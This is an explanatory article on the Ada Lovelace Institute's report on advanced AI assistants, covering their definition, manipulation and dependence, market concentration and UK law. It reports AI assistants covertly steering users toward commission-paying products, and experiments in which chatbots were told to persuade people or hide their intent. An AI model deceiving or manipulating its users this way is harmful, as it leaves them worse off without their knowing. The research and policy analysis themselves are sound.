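# The Dilemmas of Delegation: the Ada Lovelace Institute's Report on Advanced AI Assistants

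## The report and what it means by an AI assistant

*The Dilemmas of Delegation* is a 2025 report by Harry Farmer on the policy problems that AI assistants create. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, published it. The assistants it covers are conversational apps that people use for advice, company, legal help or errands. "Delegation" means handing a task, choice or judgement to an assistant, which then acts or advises in the user's place.

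The Ada Lovelace Institute started in 2018 with a mission to make data and AI work for people and society, according to its *Strategy 2025-28* (2025). Farmer's report came out in November 2025. In Influence's *November AI policy update* (2025), a round-up for public relations professionals, James Boyd-Wallis summarised it as an analysis of the challenges that "advanced AI assistants and natural-language AI agents" pose for policy. The outline of the report's questions below is based on that summary. The definition of an assistant comes from a companion publication, *The Regulation of Delegation*, and most of the examples come from two articles by Julia Smakman, a senior researcher at the institute.

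### The institute's project on assistants

The report is part of *How can (A)I help?*, an Ada Lovelace Institute project on AI assistants. The researchers set out to learn how assistants work, how they are likely to develop over the next few years, and what benefits and risks they bring in different settings. They planned to combine a literature review, legal analysis, expert interviews and research with members of the public. The institute lists these methods for the project as a whole, not for each publication.

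It also promised to explain the technology and its vocabulary, map the companies involved from design to deployment, study public attitudes, and describe the legal gaps and recommend ways to close them. The intended readers are policymakers, regulators and the public. The Ada Lovelace Institute reasons that lawmakers need to understand how companies design and release assistants before they can write sensible rules.

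The project began in August 2024 with a blog post, *AI assistants*, in which Smakman (2024) observed that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Anthropic and OpenAI had all announced plans for assistants that would stand between users and everything they do online. She attributed these plans to commercial motives. The companies had spent heavily on foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and used as the base for many different products. Assistants offered a way to earn that money back and to collect more data on users' behaviour for targeted advertising.

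In mid-2024 she found little evidence for developers' claims that assistants would raise productivity, make services such as mental health care easier to access, and save on human labour. People were using the products anyway, and Chai, a companion app, reported 4 million monthly users. Her main complaint was that firms were releasing assistants faster than either they or public bodies could establish whether the products were safe, reliable and accountable.

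The next publication was a briefing, *Delegation Nation: Advanced AI Assistants and why they matter*. Farmer's report came after it, followed very soon by *The Regulation of Delegation*, a study of how far the law of England and Wales protects people from harm by assistants. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) dates that study to 1 December 2025. Smakman and Farmer commissioned the study's legal analysis from the law firm AWO.

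### The definition, part by part

In the 2024 post, Smakman admitted that AI assistants were hard to define clearly. People used "AI assistant", "chatbot" and "AI agent" more or less interchangeably. She loosely described an assistant as a system that interacts with its user through natural language, in a human-like manner, and potentially takes actions on the user's behalf.

By the end of 2025 the institute was using the capitalised term Advanced AI Assistant, with a tighter definition. *Advanced AI Assistants*, a commentary by the law firm Wiggin, reproduces that definition from *The Regulation of Delegation*. The definition covers "AI apps or integrations, powered by foundation models", that also meet conditions on conversation, personalisation and role.

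"Apps or integrations" covers both standalone products that people download and assistants added to a phone, browser or office program. The foundation model requirement excludes older software that ran on hand-written rules. It also matters for working out who is responsible for what, because the company that sells an assistant is often not the one that trained its model. Several of the small firms that Smakman described in 2024 sold mental health, financial or legal assistants that ran on models from larger companies such as OpenAI.

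An assistant must also be able to hold a "fluid, natural-language conversation". Its replies must still make sense when the user rambles, changes the subject or refers back to something from ten minutes ago. A system limited to fixed commands and menus does not meet this requirement. Smakman pointed out in 2024 that newer systems converse so well that users find it difficult to tell the exchange from one with a real person.

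Under the report's definition, assistants also "can show" a high degree of personalisation. This requires only the capacity to personalise, so someone who has just opened an account is still using an Advanced AI Assistant. Smakman described how this works through a longer context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. A longer window has room for more of the user's past conversations, and the replies fit the user more closely as that history grows. Such an assistant therefore needs a lot of personal information, some of it more intimate than anything in a browsing record.

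The last condition is that makers have designed the system "to adopt particular human-like roles" towards its users. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) gives therapists, lawyers, personal assistants and companions as examples. This is the most distinctive part of the definition and also the least precise. People expect a lawyer to know the law and a therapist to notice when a client is getting worse, and human professions have spent decades building norms, safeguards and complaint procedures around those expectations. An app can take on the same role without any of these protections. The condition is imprecise because "designed" refers to what the maker built, which leaves open how to treat a product that users put into such a role themselves.

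The 2025 definition also leaves out action. When Smakman distinguished the new assistants from Siri and Alexa in 2024, she listed better models, longer memory and the ability to carry out more complex actions, such as booking an appointment or completing a long form. The later definition has counterparts only for the first two.

### Four cases

Siri and Alexa, as they worked in the 2010s, were not Advanced AI Assistants in the report's sense. They matched a spoken request to one of a set of functions and ran it. They didn't use a foundation model, could rarely handle a follow-up question, and personalised little beyond a name and some preferences. They did have a somewhat human-like role, with a voice and the manner of a secretary. They could also set an alarm, play a song or place an order, so the ability to act is not enough to make a product an Advanced AI Assistant. A version of Alexa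 that ran on a foundation model might well qualify, and Smakman expected the new assistants to replace the old ones among users who were already comfortable with them.

A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify. It runs on a foundation model, converses fluently, and can personalise its replies if it keeps a history of past conversations, but it is unclear whether it has a particular role. Somebody who asks a chatbot for the boiling point of ethanol is using it much like a reference book. The same product clearly has a role if its marketing presents it as a "smart intern" or its settings turn it into a tutor or a coach. The institute seems to interpret its own definition broadly. MLex reports that the term includes the latest versions of chatbots, and Smakman treats Advanced AI Assistants as a new class of chatbot. That is probably the sensible reading, though it makes the role condition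 less restrictive than its wording suggests. It remains unclear whether the definition covers a general chatbot that someone confides in every night as if it were a therapist, when its maker never offered it as one.

A companion app clearly meets every condition. It is designed to fill a human-like role, and it needs to remember its users from one day to the next to do this well. Replika, a well-known example, acts only through conversation, yet the Italian data protection authority temporarily banned it in 2023, citing breaches of data protection law and risks to minors and vulnerable people.

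An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out actions as well as producing text. To shop for its user, it might operate her web browser or send requests directly to a shop's systems through an application programming interface, which lets programs communicate with each other. Such an agent is an Advanced AI Assistant if the user tells it what she needs in ordinary language, and it keeps track of her budget and tastes and behaves like a personal shopper. However much money it spends, an agent doesn't qualify if it works in the background, reordering printer ink whenever the price falls below a set figure.

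### Why an assistant need not act

The old voice assistant fails the test even though it could act. The companion app only talks, but it passes because people delegate judgements as well as jobs. For example, a tenant who asks an assistant how to answer a letter about her housing benefit, and sends what it drafts, has delegated the part of the task that required knowledge. If the draft is wrong, she may lose the benefit, even though the assistant only drafted the letter and she sent it herself.

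Smakman describes four scenarios that the institute devised for *The Regulation of Delegation*. In one, an assistant manages a user's purchases and investments. In the other three, the assistant produces only words. A wellbeing assistant misses the signs of a user's decline, a legal assistant gives incorrect advice on housing and benefits claims, and a companion's conversation gradually moves a user towards more intolerant politics. A definition that required action would have left out most of the harms that the institute wanted the lawyers to examine. The institute's definition therefore differs from the one in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper that defines an assistant as planning and carrying out actions for a user.

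Such a broad definition makes it harder to write a single rule that suits every assistant it covers. A spending limit, or a rule that the user must confirm each purchase, is an obvious safeguard for a shopping agent but would do nothing for someone who has become attached to an AI companion. Grouping the two does make it easier to see what they share, chiefly the user's trust.

### Three questions

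According to Influence, Farmer examines the problems that arise when assistants do not work as intended, and those that may arise even when they work as designed. He also considers what it would mean for the balance of power between firms and the public if assistants became the main way people access the internet and digital information, as technology industry leaders say they want.

The familiar kind of problem is an assistant that fails. In a case Smakman cited in 2024, New York City's chatbot for local business owners gave them wrong advice that would have led them to break the law. Both the city and the business owners would have preferred correct answers, and a more accurate chatbot would have removed the harm.

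Harm from an assistant that works as designed is different because the maker's intentions need not match the user's interests. Suppose a company builds a shopping assistant to steer people towards products on which the company earns a commission. In 2024, Smakman warned of a similar possibility, that firms could use what an assistant learns about someone to nudge that person towards purchases that do them no good. A more capable assistant of this kind would do more harm, since it would be better at steering people. Testing for errors would not catch the problem, because the assistant would be working as its maker intended.

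A rough way to separate the two kinds of harm is to ask whether anyone would still get hurt if the product did exactly what its maker wanted. The answer is not always clear. In the institute's wellbeing scenario, the assistant fails when it overlooks a user's worsening state and does not refer her to professional help. The same scenario includes emotional dependency and social withdrawal, which can result from the attentive, soothing manner that is the product's selling point. In the purchases scenario, the assistant makes decisions that are not in the user's best financial interests, and the cause could be either incompetence or the business model. Either way, the user sees a depleted account and may be unable to tell why.

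The two kinds of harm also reinforce each other. Smakman argues that assistants' human-like tendencies and endlessly supportive attitudes tend to win them a large degree of trust, and that users who trust an assistant become less likely to look critically at what it recommends. If she is right, a design that wins trust makes any later mistake more harmful, because fewer people will catch it. An assistant that was nearly always right could reasonably be trusted not to make mistakes, but users who no longer check anything would be more exposed to an assistant that steers them.

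The question about power concerns what happens when very many people delegate at once, and it would remain even if each of them were content with the service. In an interview that Google Workspace published with Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, the editors suggested that assistants could make possible "a universal interface". Someone who wants a kettle today will probably look at a page of results, compare a few shops and ignore the advertisements. With an assistant as the interface, she asks for a kettle and gets one or two suggestions. The company that runs the assistant has then decided which manufacturers she hears about, and those it leaves out lose a sale even if the advice she received was good.

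## Manipulation, dependence and market concentration

A company that decides which kettles a shopper hears about may earn more from some kettles than from others. The argument that its assistant can harm users while working as designed has four premises:

1. An assistant selects the information, ideas and products that reach its user.
2. Users come to trust the assistant and check its recommendations less.
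3. The company behind it has commercial interests, which sometimes conflict with the user's.
4. Where they conflict, the company will sometimes design the assistant to serve itself.

If all of these are true, some users will get worse results than they could have had, and few of them will find out.

Smakman explicitly states the premises about trust and selection. On selection, she writes that assistants can become gatekeepers, products that control which information, goods and services reach people. She is less explicit about money, but she warns that an assistant may promote "(hidden) commercial interests" and considers its influence on emotions and opinions new because it arises within a commercial relationship. The premise that companies will act on a conflict of interest is a reconstruction, as is the way the four premises fit together. Smakman's statements come from her article about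 *The Regulation of Delegation*, not from Farmer's report.

The reconstructed premise is also the easiest to doubt, since a firm known for bad advice would lose customers. But Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, point out that language models are expensive to run and that usage has grown faster than revenue, which makes advertising attractive. Major companies have started experimenting with sponsored content in chats, though the industry had earlier called chat advertising "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

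### A savings account at 4.0%

In a hypothetical case, a woman with £10,000 asks her assistant to find a safe savings account. The best one available pays 4.5%, but the assistant recommends one paying 4.0% because the bank gives the assistant's maker a commission for each new customer. Everything it tells her is true. The bank is sound, the account is easy to open, and the rate is better than her old one. After a year she has earned £400 in interest instead of £450, a difference of less than £1 a week that her statement doesn't show. If she leaves the money and interest in the account for five years at the same rates, the gap grows to about £295.

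A million such users would lose £50 million a year. The bank keeps that money, less any commission it pays. Someone who could examine all the recommendations might spot the pattern, but each user sees only her own, and hardly anyone would go to court over £50.

People who have never used an assistant could also lose out. A bank offers 4.5% to attract savers. If assistants increasingly send savers elsewhere, the bank has less reason to keep its rate that high.

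Salvi and his co-authors ran the closest real test of this kind of steering. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real Kindle catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When the search engine put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people picked one, about what chance would produce. The figure was only slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, it rose to 61.2%, and only 22.3% of that group noticed any bias.

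With a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning, the figure was 55.5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to hide its intent reduced its influence to 40.7%, still well above the search engine's, and only 14.6% of participants noticed bias. The results were similar across the five AI models that Salvi and colleagues tested.

The experiment measured how much the chatbot steered participants' choices, not whether it left them worse off. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, those books were no worse on average than the others. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. Once they learned of the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points. A choice of novel may also be easier to influence than a choice between two interest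 rates, at least for someone who looks up both rates.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion gives people reasons they can weigh for themselves, while manipulation bypasses or exploits their reasoning. If the assistant had shown the saver both accounts and argued that the 4.0% bank had better customer service, that would have been persuasion, even if a commission had prompted the argument. It is manipulation to leave out the better account so that she never compares the two.

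Persuasion is harder to distinguish from manipulation in a long conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 UK adults who each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after a chat averaging nine minutes. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control group. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, but made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

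*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared newer models with skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The models out-persuaded elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and stood to win up to £1,000. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

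Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more, and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could barely tell them apart.

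Presenting a user with many factual claims probably falls somewhere between persuasion and manipulation. It resembles persuasion because it offers facts, but nobody can check some 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. The technique works about as well with false claims as with true ones, so it owes part of its success to that limit. Much like the saver, a user cannot judge the advice from inside the conversation.

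These effects faded, however. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The increase in donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but the institute's scenario of a companion that gradually makes someone's politics more intolerant involves many conversations, and neither project tested repeated exposure. In both projects, the researchers instructed the models to persuade. The results are strong evidence that a company could use an assistant to persuade people, but they aren't evidence that any company does.

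Personalisation also had a smaller effect than many people feared, adding only 0.43 points on average in the 2025 experiments. But the models received at most a person's opinion, a short explanation of it and nine details such as age and party. An assistant with access to years of someone's email would have far more information, so the effect may not be as small.

### Reliance and dependence

People rely on accountants and satnavs without much trouble because they can get a second opinion or buy a map. Reliance becomes dependence when it makes an assistant hard to check, leave or do without, which can be for practical or emotional reasons. This matters because dependent users are less likely to notice bad advice, and less likely to switch assistants when they do.

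In a survey of 2,028 people for the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but only 8% did so every week and 4% every day. Many of these people may be able to stop, so the figures don't measure dependence. The AI Security Institute found a better sign of dependence when it studied a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, a companion app. The forum normally received about 33 posts an hour, but during one outage posting rose to more than 30 times the average, and many users described anxiety, restlessness or poor sleep. People who didn't mind the outage had little reason to post, so the study doesn't measure how common these reactions are.

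*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence of practical dependence. The researchers recruited 1,222 people for three randomised trials. One group worked on a set of problems with a GPT-5 assistant in a sidebar, and the control group worked without it. The researchers then removed the assistant and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip a problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping was a rough measure of giving up.

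| Task | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, control group | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial may have overstated the gap because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants with an assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. The second trial used a pretest without AI to fix this, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, although it was in the reading trial.

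How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. In the second trial, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. People chose how to use the assistant, so Liu and colleagues don't treat the difference as proof of causation.

These sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test came straight afterwards, so they don't establish whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over months. But they make it plausible that someone who hands over every savings decision will become worse at making them, or less willing to try.

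### How a few firms could end up in control

If one or two companies supplied most people's assistants, banks would have to pay the commission in the savings example to reach customers at all. According to Wiggin, *The Regulation of Delegation* warns that assistants could distort markets. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) explain in detail how this could happen in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. They expect the first successful AI agents to be "platform agents", which large technology companies control and design around their own business interests.

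Defaults give such companies an advantage because most people use what is already in front of them. A firm with hundreds of millions of users can put its assistant in front of them without first persuading them to choose it. Google handles close to 90% of online searches, and more than 3 billion people use Meta's apps. Those users also generate records of everyday tasks, which the companies can use to build better agents.

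Stored personal data makes it hard to switch assistants. After a few years an assistant may have stored details of its user's diet, budget, family and way of writing, and a rival would have to start from nothing. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this will make an assistant harder to give up than an ordinary website. Emotional attachment would make switching harder still, so the worry about dependence, which Gabriel and colleagues share, also bears on competition between firms.

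Control of devices works in a similar way. The company behind a phone's operating system can decide which assistant opens at the press of a button and which apps may read notifications or operate other apps. If it has its own assistant, it can give that assistant access it denies to competitors. Kapoor and his co-authors expect platforms to design their systems to work best with their own agents.

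By December 2026 companies were selling assistants of roughly this kind to the public. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September, and extended them on 2 December to subscribers who pay $20 a month. *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (TechSpot, 2026) describes each one as having its own computer in the cloud. They connect to Slack and Microsoft Teams (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*). *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they can act without being asked, including by sending email and making purchases through accounts the user has connected.

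Meta's rival product, Muse, is growing quickly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it had more than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Parvez explains in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (2026) that both products can access a user's emails, logins and calendar.

The access to personal data that Kapoor and his co-authors worried about therefore already exists, but the market concentration does not. Ten million accounts amount to less than 3% of the two countries' population, and people who open an account may not rely on it for every purchase. OpenAI also earns subscription fees from Dots, which don't depend on steering users, though it could take commissions as well.

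### Would competition solve the problem?

Rival assistants could give people more choice. OpenAI is challenging much older technology companies, and Forlini names a start-up, Instinct, as another competitor. A good assistant could compare every savings account in the country in seconds, which few people do now, and move a saver's money whenever a better rate appeared. Many savers would be better off even if the assistant sometimes favoured a partner. It is fair to compare assistants with what people use today, including search results full of advertisements.

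This is a serious objection, and it is strongest where users can see what they are getting. They will notice if one assistant books the wrong train and another doesn't, but they won't notice a £50 difference in their savings. An assistant that gives honest savings advice therefore gains few customers, and several competing firms could all take commissions. Competition also requires that people can switch assistants. Firms that spoke to the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, asked for agents from different companies to work with each other and with the same services (interoperability), partly to support competition.

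The evidence of large social effects is also mixed. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that 13% of eligible UK voters used chatbots to research the 2024 general election. In its experiments, chatbots and ordinary web searches improved people's political knowledge by almost the same amount, although the institute notes that other studies have found more belief in misinformation. These chatbots were not set up to persuade anyone, so the result is consistent with the persuasion experiments if persuasion depends on the instructions a company gives its model. This is why Hackenburg and colleagues suggested in 2026 that power could shift to the suppliers of persuasive AI even if everyone had equal access to it.

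As a remedy, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar propose "agent advocates", assistants that users would control and that would act only in their users' interests, as a lawyer should for a client. An advocate would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. In the savings example, it would collect rates directly from the banks and take no commission, so it would have no reason to leave out the account that pays 4.5%. It could also combine feeds from several social networks or carry a user's data to a new service, making it easier to leave a platform.

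They do not expect the market to produce advocates on its own. They call for public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, open technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out other companies' agents. They also want credentials that link an agent to a responsible person or firm, and clearinghouses that check transactions between agents for fraud and collusion.

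They acknowledge that researchers still can't guarantee that an AI agent is loyal to its user, that a company selling advocates might later give in to the same profit motive, and that people may prefer the convenience of a big platform's product, as they have before. They reply that platform agents and advocates lie at two ends of a range, and that any movement towards advocates would help. Model quality need not be a great obstacle, since the UK AI Security Institute estimated that freely available models were only four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025.

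Cost may be a bigger problem. The user has to pay for an advocate, and at the price of a Dots subscription it would cost her $240 a year, several times the £50 she was losing on her savings. It would need to save her money in many other places, or governments would have to subsidise it. Even then, she would probably trust it and check it as little as she checked the old one, so she would be just as exposed to its honest mistakes.

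## Legal gaps and policy recommendations

A user whose assistant has misled her, by mistake or on purpose, may want redress, such as compensation or a correction. An accountability gap exists when someone suffers harm but cannot in practice hold anyone responsible for it.

Sometimes no rule covers the harm. A man whose companion app has left him lonelier may have no legal claim, even with good evidence. In other cases a rule exists but the user can't prove what happened. A saver, for example, sees only her own conversations, not the pattern of commissions. There are also cases where everyone agrees on the facts but nobody is clearly at fault. Suppose a tenant loses her case because a legal assistant gave her the wrong deadline. If its maker had tested it about as carefully as other firms test theirs, it is hard to say what the maker should have done differently.

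These problems need different remedies. Where the law has no rule, legislation is needed, while a user who lacks proof needs access to the company's records. When nobody is at fault, lawmakers still have to decide who should pay.

### Four scenarios under the law of England and Wales

For *The Regulation of Delegation*, Alex Lawrence-Archer and Lucie Audibert of AWO analysed how data protection, consumer, contract and human rights law apply to the institute's four scenarios: a wellbeing assistant, an assistant that manages purchases and investments, a legal advice assistant and a political companion. The institute chose scenarios that were realistic and involved either vulnerable users or effects that could spread through society. Hard cases like these can reveal gaps in the law, but they don't show how many people those gaps affect.

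Coverage was poor in all four, but the summaries differ in how strongly they say so. Wiggin quotes the study as finding "insufficient protection" against the likely harms, while MLex uses the stronger phrase "no meaningful protection". Smakman writes that it was difficult to find any effective route to redress, which leaves open the possibility that a few users might succeed.

The UK has no legislation aimed specifically at AI, so people harmed by an assistant have to rely on general laws, such as the UK GDPR (the main data protection law), or on rules for a particular trade, such as financial services. Smakman explains that the stronger rules often apply only to products that meet a specific threshold.

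### A wellbeing assistant that misses the signs

Suppose a woman talks to a wellbeing app every evening for six months. She sleeps less and less, stops seeing her friends and tells the app that she can't cope. It answers warmly each time and never suggests that she see a doctor. Eventually she becomes so ill that she spends three weeks in hospital.

Medical device law requires manufacturers to show that their products are safe and work as described, but it covers an assistant only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. This app's maker advertises "wellbeing or emotional support", which Smakman thinks is unlikely to qualify. The same software might well qualify if its maker advertised it as a treatment for depression. A maker can therefore stay outside the stricter rules through its choice of words, even if the app's users have the same problems either way.

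Regulators know that intended purpose is a difficult concept for AI. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which oversees medical devices, held a workshop on it in February 2026, which its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes. The workshop dealt with AI as a medical device, so it is probably more useful to manufacturers who accept that their products are medical devices than to users of products sold without that label.

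Without medical device law, the woman could sue for negligence. She would have to show that the maker owed her a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and caused her illness by doing so.

She has little evidence. The UK GDPR entitles her to general information about how the company processes her data, but not to an account of how the assistant operated in her case. If the app has kept a transcript, she can read what the assistant told her. She can't tell whether the maker had built in a check for signs of crisis, whether that check failed, or whether other users had already complained. A court could order the company to disclose documents once a case was under way, but she would first need a lawyer willing to start one with so little evidence. She would also have to show that advice to see a doctor would probably have made a difference.

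The standard of care is just as uncertain. If she were suing a human therapist, other therapists could give evidence about what a reasonably competent one would have done. Smakman points out that assistants are too new to have a well-defined standard. A court might compare the app to a therapist, because it plays that role, and the maker would lose. But if the court compared it to other wellbeing apps, which may all miss the same signs, the maker could easily win.

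Product liability law would let her avoid proving fault, but she would still have to show that the product was defective. A product is defective if its safety is not what "persons generally are entitled to expect". In a commentary, barristers at Outer Temple Chambers discuss how hard this is to judge for ChatGPT Health, which had been on the market for less than a week when they wrote. Lawyers also disagree about whether downloaded software counts as a product. The barristers argue that it should, since the method of delivery makes no difference to what the customer has bought.

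The maker could also point to the woman's own behaviour. Courts may expect people to have limited the harm where they could, so Smakman warns that relying too heavily on an assistant could weaken a claim. This seems harsh when the product encouraged her to rely on it.

Even if she won, the compensation would probably cover her illness but not the months of dependence and withdrawal before it. English negligence law generally compensates for a recognised psychiatric illness, not for distress or loneliness alone.

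### The case for existing law

British governments have so far left AI mostly to existing regulators. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, although none deals only with AI. Smakman takes the lack of a timetable for an AI Bill as a sign that ministers think existing rules already cover AI.

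Existing rules sometimes apply to new products. The law firm Ashurst notes that an agent that gathers information from several websites could count as a search service under online safety law. Its provider would then have to assess and reduce the risk that users encounter illegal content, such as fraud, or content harmful to children.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded in the summer of 2026 that existing principles of contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence) would govern most harms from AI. The Taskforce, an expert group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, expects English law to be flexible enough to deal with any new issues. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* supports this view and argues that courts can extend tort law in small steps.

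A 2025 policy brief by the think tank interface, written in cooperation with the institute, acknowledges that tort law already supplies basic principles for deciding who is liable when an AI agent causes harm. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* reports that the Taskforce used the institute's framework for identifying the organisations involved. Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the Taskforce considered which principles a court would apply to a case in front of it, while the institute asked whether an ordinary user could bring a case and win.

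Existing law protects the client best in the legal advice scenario. The assistant is linked to a legal centre that serves people on legal aid, so a client who gets bad advice can hold the centre responsible. The Taskforce's statement covers professional liability and negligent misrepresentation, and courts have long dealt with advisers who get the law wrong. But if the client used a similar app at home, no professional would be responsible for the advice. She would have to sue the maker, and Smakman doubts that failing to stop an assistant from inventing law would clearly breach the standard of care.

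The law is less straightforward when an assistant buys something its user never wanted. Smakman lists the legal status of such "decisions" among the questions that existing frameworks were not built for. The Taskforce expressly excluded the formation of contracts by AI, so its statement does not settle whether the user must pay. It also excluded data protection, the area of law that limits what the user can find out about the assistant.

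A hidden commission, by contrast, may not require a new rule. Consumer law already forbids traders from leaving out information that customers need for a purchase, and a regulator could enforce this on behalf of everyone affected. But as with the savings account, someone first has to notice the commission.

The political companion is the hardest case for the ministers' view. A user who has gradually become more intolerant has lost no money and may be pleased with his new beliefs. Smakman says the law offers no clear recourse for this kind of influence. Online safety duties wouldn't help much either, because an adult may lawfully hold and discuss intolerant opinions.

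The law has a good reason to leave this gap. Newspapers, priests and friends all change people's politics, and a right to sue over persuasion would threaten free speech. Smakman replies that a company can influence many users at once, after learning what each of them believes. This supports requiring companies to disclose how they instruct their assistants more than it supports letting individual users claim damages.

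In February 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a parliamentary committee of MPs and peers, questioned the equality, data protection and communications regulators. Computer Weekly reports that regulators warned that legal powers alone could not deal with AI's ethical harms, and said they needed more money and closer cooperation.

### Proposals for reform

The institute published its legal analysis before making concrete recommendations. In December 2025, Wiggin reported that the institute planned to work on these with others over the following few months, and AWO also expected proposals for legal reform. At that point, Smakman offered policymakers general advice. She saw no easy fixes and urged them to consider the combined effect of assistants on democracy and the economy as well as the dangers in each setting.

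In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights made detailed proposals in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), after an inquiry with more than 70 written submissions and ten evidence sessions. The inquiry covered much more than assistants, including facial recognition, the profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for discipline, but its conclusions resemble the institute's. The committee found the law "patchy and confused", with gaps that leave people unable to get redress.

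The committee was particularly critical of how companies share responsibility. It thought large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses often have fewer resources and are less able to prevent harm. For example, the hospital patient might win her case against a small firm whose wellbeing app runs on a larger company's model, and find that the firm can't pay.

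The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an AI Bill that would require every company that designs, develops or deploys AI to take reasonable care to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Companies whose role or product creates more danger would have heavier duties, and systems with a high risk of harm would need approval before release. If a code of practice specified what a wellbeing app must be tested for, the standard of care would be much clearer, because a court could compare the maker's work with the code.

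Low-risk systems would face lighter rules. The committee's examples are shopping, planning social events and simple administrative tasks (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). Lighter rules are sensible for an assistant that might order the wrong item, but they work less well for one that earns commissions from sellers, since small losses to a million users add up to a large one. A system of risk levels would need to count harm across all users to account for this.

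The committee proposes banning the most dangerous uses of AI, including subliminal techniques, inappropriate profiling and emotional inference, meaning software that guesses how people feel. It would also ban very powerful AI that could escape human control. The ban on emotional inference could prevent a companion app from exploiting its user's moods, but a broad version would create a problem for wellbeing apps, which have to infer something about a user's emotions to notice that she is getting worse. The committee wants a public consultation on the exact prohibitions, which would be the place to deal with such cases.

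Companies would also have to tell people when they use AI in ways that significantly affect them, and explain what they use it for. This would help a job applicant who doesn't know software ranked her application. Someone using an assistant already knows she is talking to a machine, but she lacks an explanation of the advice it gave her.

The committee considers a "human in the loop" insufficient if that person is not meaningfully involved in an automated decision. By the same reasoning, if a caseworker at the legal centre approved every draft letter without reading it, her approval would not protect anyone.

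Finally, a single independent regulator would monitor AI harms, receive complaints, write codes of practice and punish companies that break the rules. The regulator could do more for the saver than a right to sue, if it could examine recommendations across many users. It would need technical staff and enough money to do this.

### The government's response

The government had two months to reply. In the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), posted on 1 December, campaigners and researchers complained to the prime minister that the 14 November deadline had passed without a response. They asked for a bill with binding duties for companies, prohibitions and an independent regulator.

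Ministers have acted on other AI risks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes a set of measures the government announced on 12 October. A week later, the government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment would help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with more detailed regulations to follow. The amendment could matter when an agent breaks into another company's computers, but it would not help a user whose own assistant gave her bad advice.

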